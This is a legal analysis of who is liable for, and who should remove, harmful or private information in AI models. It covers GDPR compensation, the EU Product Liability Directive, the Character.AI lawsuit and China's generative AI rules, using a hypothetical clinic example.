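Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. GDPR.eu's *Art. 82 GDPR Right to compensation and liability* sets out who owes it. A controller is liable for damage from any unlawful processing it is involved in. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

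If several companies are responsible for the same damage, each owes the patient the whole sum, so the patient doesn't have to work out who did what. Under *Chapter VIII Remedies, liability and penalties*, a company that has paid in full can then claim back the others' shares. GDPR's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that a judge may divide the compensation between companies in the same court case, but only if the patient still receives the full amount.

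Suppose the patient proves a loss of €6,000, made up of €1,000 for counselling and €5,000 for distress, and a court finds the consultancy three-quarters responsible. These sums are invented.

| Situation | Who pays the patient | What that company recovers | Final cost to the clinic | Final cost to the consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient sues the clinic | Clinic, €6,000 | €4,500 from the consultancy | €1,500 | €4,500 |
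| The patient sues the consultancy | Consultancy, €6,000 | €1,500 from the clinic | €1,500 | €4,500 |
| The consultancy is bankrupt | Clinic, €6,000 | Nothing | €6,000 | Nothing |

The cloud company owes nothing if it can prove it only ran the adapter it was told to run. The developer never had the records, so it wasn't involved in this processing.

The clinic pays something even though the consultancy ignored its instructions, because a controller can be at fault for trusting a processor too easily. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) describes a German example, in which a music streaming service's contract with a processor ended in December 2019. The day before it ended, the processor emailed to say that it would delete the data the next day. It moved the data to a test environment instead, and from November 2022 hackers offered users' details for sale. The streaming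 service didn't obtain confirmation of deletion until February 2023.

In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the service had been at least slightly negligent because it had accepted an announcement that didn't cover every copy and hadn't asked for written confirmation afterwards. The clinic in the example did get a confirmation, which helps its case, but Clyde & Co advises controllers to ask for evidence of deletion too, and to check it. The law firm still thinks the judgment is wrong, and argues that the court should have asked whether the processor's security was adequate, because the user complained about a theft, not about the processor keeping the data.

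The amount of compensation is often the weak point of a claim. The German court treats mere loss of control over data as damage, but Clyde & Co mentions only €100 for it. The EU Court of Justice accepted in 2025 that fear or annoyance can count if the claimant demonstrates it. It also ruled that a company's degree of fault can't affect the sum, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non material damages under the GDPR*. Arpali (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*, writes that claimants struggle to link the breach to the damage when the company has most of the information. Saved copies of the assistant's answers would help the patient a great deal with this.

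Compensation of €100 a person gives a company little reason to remove anything. Paying one patient would cost the clinic less than training a new adapter, which takes about $800 of computing. If the adapter held the records of 5,000 patients and all of them claimed, compensation would total €500,000, but few people sue over €100. For most leaks, erasure orders and fines therefore matter more than damages.

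A model repository could also face these claims if a court applied *Russmedia* to it, and its immunity as a host wouldn't protect it, as Mondaq's *Toward a two tier liability regime for online platforms* confirms. A claimant might then prefer to sue a large repository rather than a small uploader, since either could owe the full amount.

### Injuries and the new Product Liability Directive

A second EU law, the Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products, including physical harm, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

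Claims must be for death, injury, property damage or the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but a privacy breach alone isn't enough, so the leaked operation date remains a matter for GDPR. Only individuals can claim, so the publisher has to rely on copyright law.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product, and its preamble adds that this includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. Information isn't a product, however, so a company might compare a harmful answer to a mistake in a book, though that comparison is unconvincing for a medical assistant. The preamble also makes manufacturers liable for harm from unexpected behaviour if they designed a product that could develop it.

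Member states have to write the directive into their own law, but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an injured Austrian might have to wait or rely on older rules.

Suppose the clinic launches its assistant in January 2027, and the assistant wrongly tells a patient they have diabetes. The patient takes a relative's tablets, collapses, and loses €40,000 in wages and expenses. Taking someone else's medicine was careless, so a court reduces the award by a quarter, to €30,000.

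The consultancy built the assistant, so it is probably a manufacturer. So is the clinic, because the definition includes anyone who has a product made for them or puts their name on it. The developer supplied a component, the base model, and is liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The developer has a good defence if the fault came from the assistant's design, such as the decision to let a general-purpose model suggest diagnoses.

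As under GDPR, the patient can collect the whole €30,000 from any liable company, and national law determines how the companies share it. No contract can reduce what they owe the patient. But a company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to seek repayment from that firm. If the clinic had agreed to this with the consultancy and then paid the patient, it couldn't recover anything from the consultancy.

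The patient may not know what went wrong inside the model. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to prove otherwise.

### Updates, modifications and free software

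A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence doesn't work for a defect caused by software within the manufacturer's control, including a missing update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that can supply updates still has control.

The developer of a closed model clearly still controls it after release. The developer of open weights can publish a new version but can't install it for anyone, and under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer isn't liable if the owner doesn't install an update that was offered. A developer that promptly publishes a correction is therefore in a much better position than one that knows of a dangerous fault and does nothing. The directive doesn't itself require updates, and a better version doesn't prove that the old one was defective.

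A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer too. Unlike the Commission's guidance on downstream modifiers, this rule has no threshold for computing. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee
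- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A business could meet this test by spending a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning. But removing safeguards might not meet it, because most developers of open weights can foresee that someone will remove them.

The modifier isn't liable if it proves that the defect is in a part it didn't affect. The consultancy therefore has another reason to keep its adapter separate, because it can detach the adapter and show that the base model makes the same mistake. If it merged the adapter into the model, it would have to explain which of the 400 billion parameters its training had affected.

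The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading it to an open repository doesn't change that. If a university published the base model for research, the clinic and consultancy could be liable for its defects, but the university could not. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a technology company that gives away weights, because free supply can still be commercial. The exclusion may also not cover a model whose licence forbids some uses, because the preamble describes open-source software as software that anyone can freely use and modify.

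### The American claim against Google

The closest American ruling concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of the case to continue, including claims against Google.

The court accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component part. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* attributes this to the allegation that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I." The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app's maker. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains that both theories drew on Google's supply of cloud infrastructure, including specialised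 chips, which went beyond ordinary business services. The case therefore matters to hosts as well as developers.

As AI Laws describes the ruling, the app could be a defective product because of its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not because of the ideas in its conversations. An American patient would therefore do better to argue that the clinic's assistant lacked a filter for diagnoses than to argue that one answer was wrong.

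The ruling came before trial, at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In July 2025, the court refused to let the defendants appeal early (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). Character.AI later settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), so the case didn't produce a verdict on whether a model's developer must pay for harm caused by another company's app.

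The developer of the clinic's model is in a stronger position than Google was. It published its weights and never worked with the clinic, so a claimant would have to show that the base model itself was defective. A cloud company that sells the clinic its standard service could also argue that its case differs from Google's.

Congress may decide the question before the courts do. The National Law Review (2026) describes a Senate bill that would apply product liability standards to AI tools. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want users as well as makers to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models.

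### Why money is easier to share than the work

Both EU laws deal with a chain of companies by letting the victim collect full compensation from one of them. This works because the money is worth the same to the patient whichever company pays. But although a court can make the clinic pay for a defect in the base model, it can't make the clinic retrain that model, because the clinic has never seen the training data.

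According to Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, the work is hard to assign because each company has an "accountability horizon": it knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. The clinic doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know that the clinic exists. Often nobody knows enough about both the training and the use to assess the risk properly. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, research on who supplies whom is still relatively underdeveloped, so a regulator may not know much more about the chain than the companies do.

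One response is to stop looking for a single responsible company. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that the problem has prompted calls for strict liability, which requires no fault, and for enterprise liability, which treats the companies in a venture as one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That is more useful for removal, because there is no point in giving a duty to a company that can't carry it out.

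| Company | What it can do | What it knows | What acting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep material out before release; correct later versions | The training data, but few of the uses | About $120 million in computing to retrain in the clinic example |
| Model repository | Stop new downloads from its site | What uploaders and complainants tell it | Little for one model, much more to test them all |
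| Fine-tuner | Retrain its own derivative | Its own data and its customer | About $800 in computing in the clinic example |
| Deployer | Filter answers or switch the assistant off today | The users, the purpose and the answers | Little for a filter; possibly the whole product if it must withdraw |

### The case for putting the duty on developers or hosts

Cobbe and colleagues make the best argument against leaving removal to companies further down the supply chain. Under the draft AI Act they examined, a customer that used a system for a new purpose could have become responsible for how another company had trained and tested it. The customer couldn't have met that duty, and the company that could have met it would have had no duty to. They warned that firms might only pretend to comply. The final Act partly answers this objection by giving developers of general-purpose models their own duties.

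The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied in the parliamentary debate that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which don't yet apply.

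The comparison with a charger works well for dangerous biology, which the developer could have left out of the training data, but not for the patient's operation date, which the developer never had. Even where the developer is the right party to act, it mostly loses the power to remove something durably once it publishes the weights. Marino and colleagues also warn that unlearning some people's data can expose information about others whose data remains, and that malicious users could send false deletion requests.

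Researchers reasonably fear that developers would stop publishing weights if they had to answer for every later use. A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. Developers could be required to test for foreseeable dangers before release and publish corrections afterwards, without being responsible for what a stranger's fine-tuning adds. Exempting free models completely would go too far, because it would excuse the only party that can keep harmful material out of every copy.

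The argument for making hosts act is mostly practical. Thousands of uploaders may be anonymous or abroad, while a few sites distribute most of their models. Gorwa and Veale see these sites as a "regulatory access point", where the law can reach many people at once, though they want hosts to build the expertise to act carefully and proportionately. A repository can stop new downloads of a model within minutes, which no other company in the chain can do for a model it didn't make.

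The main objection to making hosts liable is that they would remove too much. If a repository earns €50 from a small model and fears a claim for €100,000, removal is cheaper whenever the chance of liability is above 0.05%, even if the model is almost certainly lawful. Research would suffer too. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale mention detecting toxic speech as a legitimate use for such tools.

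Hosts can reduce this problem by restricting access instead of deleting, and by letting uploaders appeal. It also helps if liability begins only after a specific, well-supported notice. A duty to check every model in advance would be harder to justify, except in obvious cases such as an adapter advertised for making sexual images of a named woman.

### The case for putting it on fine-tuners or deployers

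EU lawmakers have partly adopted the argument that the fine-tuner should be responsible. They reason in the preamble to the Product Liability Directive that whoever substantially modifies a product is responsible for making sure it is safe. This is hard to dispute for information that the fine-tuner added, because the consultancy that did the fine-tuning has the data, the adapter and the skills.

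The argument fails when the harmful knowledge was already in the base model. Otherwise, a consultancy with five employees could be liable for 15 trillion tokens of training data that it didn't choose. The directive's exemption for unaffected parts helps, but the consultancy has to prove that it applies, and a small firm may not be able to afford the lawyers and experts. A consultancy with enough bargaining power can ask larger customers to agree not to seek repayment from it. Excusing small firms altogether would be unfair to the patient, because a leak from a small company harms them just as much. It makes more sense to limit a small firm's duties for the base model to testing, filtering and passing the complaint on.

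Technology companies have argued that the deployer should have to act, most clearly when they told the UK's data protection regulator that they have little influence over how customers use their models. The clinic chose to give patients an assistant and knows what they use it for. It is also the only company that patients are likely to contact, and it can act before anyone knows where the information is stored.

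Cobbe and colleagues show that large AI providers often offer small customers non-negotiable standard contracts, keep control of the model, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. Making the clinic responsible for everything would reward providers for this arrangement. The clinic might be unable to fix the problem or afford to switch providers.

The patient's and publisher's cases suggest separating the duty to act first from the duty to repair. The deployer is the best party to receive a complaint, block the output and find out where the knowledge is. The company whose training put it there should then remove it at its own expense, if it still can. Under this division the clinic couldn't turn the publisher away, but it wouldn't have to retrain a base model either. The division is weakest in the security agency's case, because a deployer can filter its own assistant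 but not the copies of the model that people have downloaded. For dangerous knowledge, the developer therefore has to act before release.

### China's rule for service providers

China puts the duty to act on a single party, the company that offers the generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and delete it. The provider must also correct the model, for example through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Article 11 also requires the provider to handle people's requests to correct or delete their personal information.

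A service provider can be a company that built its own model or one that offers somebody else's, including through a programming interface. If the clinic's assistant were in China, the patient would naturally complain to the clinic, which couldn't reject the complaint on the grounds that another company had trained the model. The measures don't cover a developer that offers no service to the public. A technical standard from February 2024 partly filled that gap by limiting providers to base models registered with the authorities.

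The rule goes further than most European law because it requires providers to suppress the content and also change the model. An earlier draft gave them three months to prevent the same content from appearing again, but the final version requires only that they act promptly. Three months would have been plenty of time to make a new adapter, but a small company that depended on another firm's base model would have had no realistic chance of meeting the deadline.

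Over-removal is a much more serious objection in China, because the measures also require content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid generating material the state considers subversive. A provider that fears punishment will block political discussion along with private data. Another country could assign duties the same way without adopting China's definition of illegal content, but the Chinese experience shows the danger of combining broad prohibitions with a duty to act quickly.

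In 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a complaint that a website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, using a model supplied by another company. The court ordered the website's operator to pay 10,000 yuan and to take measures such as keyword filtering, so that ordinary prompts would no longer produce the character. It refused the claimant's request to have Ultraman deleted from the training data because the operator hadn't trained the model.
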